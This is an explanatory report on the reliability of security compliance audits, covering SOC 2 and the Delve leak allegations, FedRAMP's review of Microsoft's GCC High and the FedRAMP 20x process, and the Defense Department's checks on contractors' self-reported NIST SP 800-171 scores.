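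Some vendors sell both the compliance software and the audit. According to YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, Thoropass is both a software company and a licensed audit firm. It assigns an auditor on the first day, and its customers report finishing SOC 2 audits up to 60% faster. Some of that saving is probably harmless, since a client who meets the auditor early will waste less time collecting the wrong evidence. But an auditor who finds a failed control has to report it against a customer of their own employer, and that customer may have used the employer's software to run the control.

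An August 2026 press release from RISCPoint, *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), compared the market to the accounting firm that collapsed after its work for Enron. RISCPoint has a commercial interest in the subject, but security managers seem to share its worry, according to a survey covered in Fadilpašić's *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk* (2026). The survey measured opinion, so it can't show whether fast reports are less accurate. Several hundred leaked reports from one vendor are better evidence.

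### The Delve affair

Delve, founded in 2023, sold software that it said could get a company through SOC 2 in days. Inc. put Delve's value at $300 million.

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, claiming that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to customers' audit reports open to anyone on the internet, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive soon wrote to customers. He confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but called the fraud claims false and told customers that their reports were valid.

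In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026) published the detailed accusations in *Delve*. DeepDelver is an anonymous author who worked for one of Delve's customers and compared notes with people at others. As evidence, the article gives a customer's story and an analysis of the leaked files.

According to the story, Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. The price included a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, but DeepDelver says the test never happened. The software offered ready-made policies, ten standard risks and minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, and the customer could accept each with a click. DeepDelver says Delve marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete even for employees who had skipped those steps.

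Outsiders cannot check most of this. It is somewhat more credible because the author admits that the company knowingly adopted policies that were untrue and kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to a prospective customer's security questions.

The files are easier to check, because DeepDelver published them. There were 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type 2. DeepDelver searched the section in which each company describes its own system for a sentence about security software on employees' devices, and found it in 493 reports. A sentence with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. The search showed only that the reports shared certain sentences, but some later accounts overstated this. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, for example, calls the 493 reports "near-identical". DeepDelver also claims that little else differed between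 reports. Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, which is a fair explanation for the system descriptions, since lawyers and accountants often reuse text.

That explanation is much weaker for the test results, which accountants are supposed to write after looking at the evidence. All 259 Type 2 drafts had the same note against the same four controls, stating that the accountant couldn't test them because nothing relevant had happened. According to the drafts, no company had had a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff or roles, or lost a customer. Any one startup might go three months without any of these. But even if each company had a 99% chance of avoiding a significant staff change, there would be only about a 7% chance that all 259 did, and the other claims would have to be true as well.

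The fourth control was that the company had insurance against cyberattacks. An accountant can test that by asking to see the policy, whether or not there has been an attack. But all 259 drafts stated that the control could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents. The mistake was probably copied from a single template.

DeepDelver's most serious claim is that some of the drafts already contained the accountant's tests, results and final opinion before the customer had supplied a company description, a network diagram or a signature. If the accountants signed those drafts unchanged, the conclusions were written before the examination.

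Delve says it didn't decide what the accountants signed. It described itself as a software platform that connects customers with independent auditors, and compared its role to that of tax preparation software. "We have never signed an audit report," the company said, according to a timeline from Infinity Compliance. It also denied that its draft templates were ready-made evidence. The Tech (2026) reported that in a video on 3 April, the founders called the affair "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said the posts relied partly on fabricated claims and on data taken out of context.

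Delve says the attacker posed as a customer. That may be true, but it wouldn't make the files less genuine, and the chief executive had already told customers that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports. The founders also offered customers free new audits from a new network of auditors, which was reasonable but odd if the old reports were sound.

Delve exposed draft reports, and those drafts shared much of their text, including test results. It is still disputed whether accountants examined anything before they signed. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms were rubber stamps based in India that worked through American shell companies. The best way to find out whether the accountants did any testing would be to compare the drafts with the signed versions and look at the accountants' working papers, which should record what they tested and when.

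Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company in early April. Several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rivals. On 5 April Delve became a defendant in a class action in Texas, which ComplianceHub.Wiki describes. The case concerns LiteLLM, a widely used software library whose maker had got its SOC 2 report through Delve. In late March attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials and released two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes. One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. The plaintiffs had given Mercor their personal information. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports.

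Even if they are right about the reports, it would be hard to prove that a proper examination would have prevented the theft. An accountant might have asked how LiteLLM's maker protected its publishing credentials, or might have spent the time on other controls. Mercor itself was not a Delve customer. WeMoral also lists a second suit against Delve, filed in California on 21 April. The law firm Hausfeld filed a suit there over the same breach that day, but its summary of the suit, *Mercor Data Breach*, does not mention Delve. There seem to have been no charges, official findings or settlement so far, and the allegations remain unproven.

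Delve's customers face legal risk whatever the courts decide, because liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the company that relied on it, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out.

Confidentiality helps explain why none of this came out earlier. A buyer normally sees one report from each supplier, and a copied paragraph looks ordinary on its own. Someone has to compare several of the same firm's reports to notice the copying. Accountants had complained in February about reports that differed only in the client's logo, but outsiders could count the repeated sentences only after a leak.

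### Who checks the accountants

A US accounting firm that does SOC 2 audits normally has to undergo peer review every three years. Another accounting firm, which the first usually chooses and pays, selects some of the first firm's finished engagements and reads the files to judge whether the work met professional standards. The reviewer then gives a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail.

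A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file can't tell whether the next one is a copy. In a May 2026 alert, the AICPA warned reviewers that a single file is often not enough, as its technical director for peer review explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The AICPA told reviewers to find out how the firm uses outside software, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client.

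If the answers look bad, the reviewers may pull several engagements, often about five, from different partners. They compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. Work that the firm hasn't tailored to the client counts as "nonconforming", which makes a deficiency in the firm's peer review more likely. The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed engagements.

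The AICPA also planned to identify upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms from 1 June and contact the lead reviewers early. In some reviews, a specialist rechecks an engagement that the reviewer has already judged. The AICPA says these checks have improved the work of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, although it is assessing its own programme.

Five reports would have been plenty to expose copying on the scale DeepDelver describes. The new approach is less likely to catch a more careful firm, since software can now reword a template for every client at almost no cost. Peer review is also infrequent, so a firm that signs 1,000 reports a year could issue about 3,000 between reviews.

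Peer review can make accountants do the tests they are supposed to do, which is worthwhile, but nobody in the process repeats those tests. The reviewer reads the accountant's file and doesn't log in to the payroll company's systems to see whether the engineer's account is closed. If the file contains a convincing but false screenshot, the reviewer may well accept it.

### What a first audit does for a small company

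The best argument for SOC 2 is that it gets small companies to do security work they would otherwise put off. A startup with ten employees may have shared passwords, no list of who can access the customer database, and backups that nobody has tried to restore. Then a large customer asks for a report, and the founders spend a few months fixing all three. A bank that already has a security department would gain much less.

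The best argument for cheap reports is that a low price may bring in many startups that would otherwise have done nothing, so the total gain in security could be large even though each report is less reliable. That gain depends on whether the companies change anything, and they have little reason to if a vendor lets them click through ready-made evidence.

DeepDelver's account gives some support to both sides. Each employee spent about two hours on the process, including half an hour securing a laptop and half an hour on training, so even an allegedly fake audit led to some real work. But a few laptops couldn't encrypt their disks, and DeepDelver says Delve still signed off on the company's compliance with US health-data rules.

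The company tried to do the rest properly only when prospective customers asked for more evidence. Many never opened the report, but others asked for the results of the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. The company had nothing honest to send them and lost several deals. It then worked through the controls by hand with an outside security adviser. In this case, buyers who asked follow-up questions seem to have improved security more than the accountant's signature did, though one anonymous customer is not much to generalise from.

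In the Journal of Accountancy, neither the accountants nor the vendors say how many controls a first examination adds. The vendors could probably work it out, because many of their tools connect to a customer's systems soon after the customer signs up. These tools can record which accounts lack a second login step, or how long former employees' accounts stay open, both before the accountant arrives and for months afterwards. But a company that buys such a tool has already decided to improve, so the before-and-after figures alone would overstate the accountant's effect. A fairer test would compare these customers with others that use the same software but haven't yet booked an examination.

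## FedRAMP: assessing cloud services for the US government

Under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, government officials read the assessor's work before a cloud service gets full approval, a step that PCI DSS and SOC 2 don't have.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up FedRAMP in 2011. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, runs it. OMB wanted one review of each cloud service that every agency could reuse, partly because agencies that reviewed services separately sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently.

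### How a cloud service gets authorised

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the traditional process:

1. The provider finds a sponsor, an agency that wants the service and will take on the work of reviewing it.
2. The provider writes a system security plan, which describes the service and how it meets each required control.
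3. A third-party assessment organisation (3PAO), which the provider has hired, tests the controls and reports the results.
4. The provider lists the weaknesses it still has to fix, with a schedule for fixing them.
5. The agency reviews all these documents and, if it accepts the remaining risk, issues an "authority to operate".
6. FedRAMP's own staff review the assessment, and the provider deals with any problems they find. FedRAMP then lists the service as authorised, and other agencies can rely on the same documents.

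FedRAMP has three levels of requirements, depending on how much harm a breach could do. At the highest level, losing the data could have "severe or catastrophic" effects. In April 2023, about 76% of the authorisations that large agencies were using were at the middle level and 17% were at the highest.

Suppose a provider writes that it disables departing administrators' accounts within a day, and the assessor tests only a sample of permanent employees. A FedRAMP reviewer can notice that the sample leaves out contractors and ask for more testing. A customer reading a SOC 2 report could notice the gap too, but would have no authority to order another test. The FedRAMP reviewer still works from documents, as a SOC 2 peer reviewer does, so the review is not a back-check.

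The sponsor is a less independent reviewer than FedRAMP's staff because it wants to use the product. It can also start using the product at step 5, before the staff have finished their review.

Authorisation comes with continuous monitoring. The provider uploads monthly updates, which include its progress on known weaknesses, and the most important controls need retesting at least once a year. This ought to catch the lapses between annual visits that were common among card companies. But GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that the updates came as copy-protected PDFs, Word documents and spreadsheets, which agencies' monitoring software couldn't easily use. Staff had to open each file and check that it was the latest version. The website could notify them of new files, but agencies didn't know about that setting. In GAO's survey, 21 of 23 agencies thought continuous monitoring needed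 improvement.

### What the government's auditors measured

In October 2016 GSA's inspector general began an audit of how FedRAMP accredits its assessors. Early work convinced the auditors that the FedRAMP office itself had more basic problems, so they examined the office's goals instead. *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2019) concluded that those goals were too vague to establish whether FedRAMP was effective.

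FedRAMP had eight objectives at the time. One was to "promote better understanding", with no subject given. The measurable ones were mostly about volume and speed, such as authorising more services and authorising each within six months. None concerned how secure the authorised services were. FedRAMP also had a goal of maintaining internal quality controls, but no corresponding objective.

In its much larger 2019 audit, GAO surveyed 24 large agencies and 83 cloud providers, and 47 of the providers replied. It is the only one of the three audits that includes a question about whether security had improved. Eleven agencies thought FedRAMP had made their data more secure, ten saw no change, one thought its data had become less secure, and two didn't answer.

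These are opinions, and they reflect what the agencies thought of the cloud as well as of FedRAMP, because the agencies were comparing their data in an authorised cloud service with the same data before the move. The one agency that disagreed complained that it had less control over its data in the cloud, which is more an objection to cloud computing than to FedRAMP.

Twenty-two of 23 agencies found the third-party assessments beneficial, partly because a trusted assessor's work let them spend less time on their own reviews. This is efficient if the assessor is right, but agencies may also review a service less carefully because an assessor has already reviewed it.

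GAO then checked the documents for ten agency systems that ran on authorised cloud services. These documents covered the controls that the customer has to operate, so they are evidence about the agencies, not the 3PAOs. Only one of the ten security plans fully described how the agency had implemented its controls, and only three of the ten assessment reports summarised all the test results. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, left out the results for 17 controls on one of its own systems. Controls with missing results may still have been in place, but an official who approved the system couldn't have known whether they were.

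For its 2024 audit, GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 providers, two of which didn't respond. The sample was too small to represent FedRAMP as a whole. Eight providers estimated that authorisation had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million, but they had counted different things. One provider's estimate of about $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small company's $3 million included its staff, contractors and changes to its systems.

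Providers also complained of long waits. One heard nothing for months from the board of officials that used to authorise some services without a sponsor. Two said that 3PAOs interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one of them added that an assessor's interpretation could greatly increase its costs. Another had trouble finding an assessor that matched its priorities and budget.

The same audit contains some evidence that FedRAMP produced more than paperwork. Eight providers told GAO that they had to make slow and expensive changes to their services, and several said this was because they had built the services for commercial customers. Some of the changes may not have improved security. For example, two providers changed their encryption to meet a federal standard, and GAO did not test whether the new encryption was stronger. But the providers did have to change their systems, which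 is more than many of Delve's customers seem to have done for SOC 2.

None of the three audits measured breaches or compared the security of authorised and unauthorised services, though agencies used both. In GAO's 2019 survey, 15 of the 24 agencies reported using a total of 247 cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. A comparison would have provided some evidence, despite selection effects, since agencies presumably chose authorised services for their more sensitive data.

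### Microsoft's missing diagrams

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published the most detailed account of a FedRAMP review in March 2026. Its reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. The review assessed Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its Office 365 software for sensitive government data.

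The Justice Department sponsored GCC High. A 3PAO assessed it, and the department did its own evaluation and had approved it by early 2020. The documents reached FedRAMP that April. In theory, FedRAMP's staff had little left to do, because the 3PAO and the department had already applied the same requirements.

FedRAMP's reviewers soon noticed that important material was missing, including data-flow diagrams, which trace data from one server to the next and mark where the system encrypts and decrypts it. An email can pass through several servers, and an intruder could read it on any unencrypted stretch. Microsoft replied that drawing them for every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email.

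Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't specify where along the route data was encrypted. The reviewers supplied a template. They said the diagrams Microsoft returned never had enough detail, and the process never moved on from email to the other services.

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and compared its requests to a "rock fetching exercise". GAO had also criticised FedRAMP's guidance as unclear, so his complaint had some basis. But the reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which relied on decades-old code. If that is true, the missing diagrams were themselves a security concern, because a company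 that can't trace the route data takes will have trouble confirming that every part of the route is encrypted.

### What the paid assessors told officials privately

Microsoft hired two assessors for GCC High, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to speak up in confidence because it knew they might not want to criticize a paying client in an official report.

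Kratos recommended GCC High anyway. It denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP's rules required. It also says it worked openly with FedRAMP and doesn't regard those discussions as a back channel. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings.

The claim about the two firms rests on one anonymous reviewer. If it is accurate, an agency that read only the official assessment would not have known how little the assessors had been able to see. GSA says that assessors should raise such problems as formal findings so that the provider can fix them. It also says that being paid by the provider creates no inherent conflict for auditors who behave ethically. But FedRAMP's use of confidential conversations suggests that assessors did not always put their doubts in writing.

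FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, so it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. The clearest benefit of having officials read an assessor's work is that they can find fault with the assessor from the work itself, as they did with Kratos. By contrast, most outsiders questioned Trustwave's work only after its clients had lost card data.

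### Authorised because agencies already used it

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. They got in through GCC, a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised. The White House's chief information security officer called FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, who came away believing he had support to hold Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else.

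That October, Conrad ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft that it would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation. His staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review. That is 12 weeks of work for one full-time employee, spread over three and a half years, so most of that time must have been spent waiting.

Agencies had begun using GCC High before FedRAMP finished reviewing it. The Justice Department deployed it in 2020, and the department's approval put it on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process", which gave Microsoft free advertising. Other agencies and defence contractors, including Boeing, adopted it. At a meeting in December 2023, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work. She had approved the product herself, and her department could not easily stop using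 it. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions about GCC High.

In the summer of 2024 a new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and tried to examine other evidence, but got through only two of the many services, email and Teams. It found fundamental problems even in those, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly the company fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

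The team nevertheless favoured authorisation with conditions. In a summary quoted by ProPublica, it warned that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP authorised the product on 26 December 2024 and attached a report that described the product's deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

Rejecting the application became harder with every new customer. In April 2020 a rejection would have meant a dispute with one department. By late 2024 it would have disrupted several agencies and left defence contractors unsure whether they were breaking their contracts. Microsoft wanted the authorisation, and Bergin complained that the delay was holding back sales, but the company could keep selling GCC High while the reviewers waited for the diagrams. A deadline for the documents, or a ban on new government customers until Microsoft supplied them, would have given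 FedRAMP much more leverage.

Microsoft replied on 18 March 2026, the day the investigation was published. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Paul Lorimer (2026) called the reporting "flawed" and said that GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He described long exchanges with reviewers as normal for such a large system. He also said, correctly, that FedRAMP commonly authorises products with a list of items still to fix.

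Lorimer did not address the missing diagrams or the assessors' alleged private warnings. His description of the review is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the final team finished reviewing only two services. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had never received that team's negative feedback and that it has since met the conditions of the authorisation.

The reviewers complained that after more than four years they still couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure. The investigation doesn't establish that it was insecure, and describes no theft of data from the product and no case of data crossing it unencrypted.

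### Engineers in China

FedRAMP's reviewers also don't seem to have asked about another risk in GCC High. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical skill to judge their work.

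A month later ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department that February. Two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained that when "non-screened personnel" needed access, a screened operator would escort them. It did not mention that the unscreened people could be foreigners working from China. The department's IT agency accepted the plan.

Kratos assessed Microsoft annually, and Microsoft says it showed Kratos the escort process, though not federal officials directly. Kratos told ProPublica that it checks whether companies document their controls accurately. It did not say whether Microsoft had done so here, or whether the assessors knew where the engineers were.

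Everything Microsoft wrote about escorts may have been true. An assessor could have watched a session, seen an escort present, and passed the control. Testing a company against its own plan shows whether it follows the plan but does little to reveal what the plan leaves out. Someone had to think of asking which countries the engineers worked in. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, described the situation as a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

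Microsoft used the same arrangement for GCC High, even though the Justice Department barred non-citizens from helping to maintain its systems. According to a department employee, officials there learned of the arrangement from ProPublica. Microsoft acknowledges that its written plan for the department didn't mention foreign engineers, but says it had told officials about them before 2020. It also says the escorted sessions were "tightly monitored". It has stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. Neither of ProPublica's articles describes the engineers misusing their access.

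### An indictment for misleading assessors

Prosecutors allege more deliberate conduct in a case about another company's cloud platform. In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, whom Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies as a former product manager at Accenture Federal Services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) lists two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit.

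Hillmer allegedly concealed missing controls from third-party assessors in 2020 and 2021 and told others to hide the platform's true state during tests and demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

The case was still pending on 17 June 2026, when the judge refused Hillmer's request for a more detailed list of her alleged false statements. No trial or plea deal seems to have followed. According to the judge's opinion, *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), prosecutors allege, among other things, that security plans described multi-factor login and continuous monitoring as "fully implemented" when they were not.

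An assessor can test multi-factor authentication by trying to log in with only a password. But if the client chooses which accounts and machines to demonstrate, the test may miss the ones that lack protection.

The opinion also offers some evidence against the idea that assessors simply approve whatever their clients want. Prosecutors say Kratos, the firm FedRAMP had thought too gentle with Microsoft, had warned Hillmer that the platform failed more than 100 security controls and readiness requirements. The opinion doesn't make clear whether Kratos was the official assessor or an adviser, who would have less reason to go easy on a client.

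The possible penalties are much heavier than under PCI DSS, where US law sets no direct penalty for a false questionnaire. Obstructing a federal audit carries up to five years in prison. That should deter some people from staging a demonstration, though prosecutors can bring a case only if somebody uncovers the deception. In this case, according to the indictment, a colleague had repeatedly warned Hillmer that the platform didn't comply.

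### FedRAMP 20x

During the lengthy GCC High review, most other providers complained that FedRAMP was slow. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when authorisation took more than a year and sometimes almost two. Only just over 350 services had been authorised in 13 years. An earlier post by FedRAMP (2025) gives an average of fewer than 50 authorisations a year and a backlog of more than 75 services.

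OMB replaced the programme's founding policy in July 2024 with one that called for more automation and a much larger marketplace. According to FedRAMP's own history, GSA announced a new process called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025.

Providers used to describe each control in prose, but under 20x FedRAMP measures results through "Key Security Indicators". The assessment firm Schellman (2026) describes the new process as relying on automation, machine-readable evidence and continuous validation. For example, an automated check could compare the personnel office's list of departing administrators with the live accounts every night and report how many of their accounts were still open.

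The assessor's job also changes. FedRAMP warns that assessments under 20x require "different skills and a new approach". In the example of the administrators, an assessor would have to work out whether the nightly check covers every system and whether the personnel list is complete. An automated report that omits contractors repeats the error every night and is as misleading as a sample that omits them.

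According to a changelog from FedRAMP (2026), the programme replaced "authorization" with "certification" in May 2026, changed its three impact levels to four classes, and released new rules in June. FedRAMP (2026) says the classes let a provider start with a small investment and move up as agencies' interest grows. Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026) reports that providers have been able to apply for Classes B and C without an agency sponsor since 31 August.

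The table shows the results by 3 November 2026, as reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

| Class | Nearest old level | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilot, none under the full process |
| C | Moderate | About 14 from the pilot, 1 under the full process |
| D | High | None |

The only full Class C certification went to the AI company Perplexity. Nearly 100 other products had started the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. About 34 certifications in 19 months is slower than the old process's usual pace, but FedRAMP kept the pilots small and had opened Classes B and C to general applications only two months earlier. These figures measure speed and volume, as did most of the objectives that the inspector general criticised in 2019, and do not yet show whether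 20x services are more secure.

Automated evidence would probably have helped with one problem at GCC High, the slow repair of known flaws. Repair times are easy to quantify, and regular figures might have exposed the delays years earlier. They would have been much less useful for finding the engineers in China, because an indicator covers only what someone has thought to measure. A dishonest manager could also falsify automated data, though doing so every day is harder than staging one demonstration.

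FedRAMP also has fewer people to read the evidence. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration's cost-cutting left it with about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff and contractors called it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says FedRAMP's oversight is now stronger. It also says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves. Many agencies are badly placed to do so. In GAO's 2024 audit, five of the six agencies lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor an authorisation.

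Dropping the sponsor removes a reviewer that wants the product, a conflict of interest that was a serious problem in the GCC High case. It also removes one of the two government reviews at a time when the remaining reviewer has lost staff.

Some of the newer checks don't depend on assessors. Every quarter, FedRAMP itself runs a modest test of the security inboxes that providers need for urgent government messages, and publishes the results. Since July 2026, the public marketplace has also shown each product's certification history and whether it is under a corrective action plan.

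The same July update removed the public figures on how many agencies reuse each product's authorisation, which gave a rough measure of how much the government depended on a product. According to Will, FedRAMP says that agencies already widely use products with only pilot certifications, including ChatGPT, but that it lacks the data to show this. If one of those products later fails a full review, FedRAMP may again have to decide whether to refuse something that agencies already rely on.

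## What outside checks found behind defense contractors' own scores

Outside checks on US defence contractors have found self-reported security scores that were wrong by more than 200 points, on a scale with a maximum of 110.

Since the end of 2017, a clause in defence contracts has required contractors that keep controlled unclassified information on their own systems to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, or to have a plan for meeting any they don't yet meet. The Department of Defense counted about 39,200 companies a year that won contracts with the clause, 68% of them small, though many of these held no sensitive data. Contractors didn't have to report a score at first, but Friedman (2020), in *DCMA to allow updates on scores for contractor cyber regime compliance*, reported that from 30 November 2020 they would have to post one to win new contracts. A posted score can be up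 to three years old.

### How the score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much harm the gap could do. The table follows the department's scoring method, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Former employees' accounts stay open |
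| 3 | 14 | Sensitive files on a phone are unencrypted |
| 1 | 51 | New staff can take over old user names |

The remaining requirement is a system security plan, in which the contractor explains how it meets the others. It has no point value because an assessor can't score a contractor without one.

Suppose a contractor has all three gaps in the table and never scans its network for known flaws, which costs another 5 points. It requires a second login step only for administrators and people working remotely, which earns partial credit, so it loses 3 points instead of 5. Its score is 110 − 5 − 3 − 1 − 5 − 3 = 93.

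Missed requirements subtract 1, 3 or 5 points from a maximum of 110, so the score isn't a percentage. A contractor that misses only the 51 one-point requirements scores 59, while one that misses only the 44 five-point requirements scores −110, even though it meets more of the list. A contractor that misses everything loses 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points and scores −203.

Honest people can disagree about some of these deductions. For instance, a contractor may count a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency", and the rules set no standard limit on how long one can last.

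The department rates its confidence in a self-generated score as "Low". Its staff can do a "medium" assessment by reading the security plan and looking for requirements it doesn't properly address. In a "high" assessment, they also examine evidence such as recent scan results and watch demonstrations, preferably on site.

### What the inspector general found in 2019

Before contractors had to post scores, the department mostly trusted them to comply. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), requested by the Secretary of Defense, examined whether that trust was justified.

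The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 whose contracts had expired or who held no relevant data on their own systems, then added one they had criticised in an earlier audit, which made ten. One of the ten used government equipment, so the auditors tested the security controls of only nine.

All nine contractors had gaps in multi-factor authentication, and two closed them during the audit. The table lists the main weaknesses the auditors reported.

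| Weakness | Contractors, of nine |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor login still not fully in place | 7 |
| Known flaws not fixed in time | 6 |
| Data on removable media unprotected | 6 |
| No proper reports or reviews of system activity | 3 |
| Staff access not limited to what their jobs required | 3 |
| No scans for network flaws | 2 |
| Poor physical security | 2 |

The sample was tiny and wasn't random, so these counts can't give an industry-wide rate. The auditors also faulted contractors for short passwords and slow automatic screen locks, but those findings are weaker because NIST SP 800-171 sets no minimum password length or time limit for locking.

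The findings on known flaws are harder to dispute, because the auditors compared each contractor's scans with its own policies. One contractor's scan in July 2018 found 638 flaws. In September, 432 of them were still there, including 37 rated critical, and one had been public since December 2015. An official at the company said a full list of unfixed flaws would take too much effort to maintain.

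The audit led to some repairs, at least in the short term. Two contractors fixed their login systems. One sent a screenshot as proof, and the auditors confirmed the other's fix themselves. But the contractor from the earlier audit still hadn't finished the same fix in November 2018, 18 months after the auditors first reported the problem. It said its administrators had to configure 200 workstations by hand.

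### Why nobody had checked

The government offices that managed these contracts had no process for verifying contractors' security, and often didn't know which contracts involved sensitive data. The Army Corps of Engineers' representative for one contractor didn't know about the security clause. A Navy lawyer thought that a contractor's self-certification was sufficient oversight and that the Navy had no contractual right to check. The Missile Defense Agency believed two contractors were fully compliant because they had written plans for fixing their weaknesses.

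The department had encouraged some of this. In a 2017 memo, it told contracting offices that the clause didn't require them to monitor contractors, and one contractor said officials had told it that the department would keep relying on self-certification. A small company could understandably treat the standard as a low priority when its customer had apparently promised not to check compliance.

Even when a contractor reported a problem, the government could be slow to act. In one case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible agency dealt with it promptly.

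The 2019 audit led the department to start CMMC, the certification programme whose third-party stage it suspended in July 2026, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). But when the DoD Office of Inspector General examined ten research contractors for a 2022 report, contracting officers still weren't verifying compliance, and four of the contractors had left inactive accounts enabled. In October 2023, 24 of the auditors' recommendations on oversight were still open, some after four years, according to the office's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023).

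### The department re-scores its contractors

Results from the department's own assessors, at the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), have depended heavily on whom they assessed. DIBCAC began in 2019 with some of the largest contractors. Its director, King, wrote in *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC* that the first 16 assessments found strong programmes that exceeded the minimum requirements. Those assessments were voluntary, so contractors that expected to do badly could decline.

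In March 2022, DIBCAC announced that it would use medium assessments to survey smaller companies. DIBCAC official Nick DelRosso presented early results that September, according to *CyberAB September Town Hall*, a blog post by the compliance firm Etactics. Sixteen contractors had given themselves an average score of about 56, while DIBCAC gave them an average of about −58.

The blog post doesn't explain how DIBCAC chose the 16 contractors. Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement*, from a compliance vendor, says the department has used medium assessments to check suspicious scores. If DIBCAC picked contractors it already doubted, the 114-point gap would overstate the problem among other contractors. But the scores the 16 claimed averaged 56, so DIBCAC wasn't checking only contractors that claimed perfect scores.

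A bigger problem with reading these results as a measure of security is that a medium assessment is a review of the security plan. DIBCAC gives no credit for a plan that merely repeats a requirement or affirms that the company meets it. A company with good controls will therefore score poorly if its plan is badly written, and a well-written plan can earn points for a control that doesn't exist. The 114-point gap is good evidence that the self-scores lacked support, but weaker evidence of how many controls were missing.

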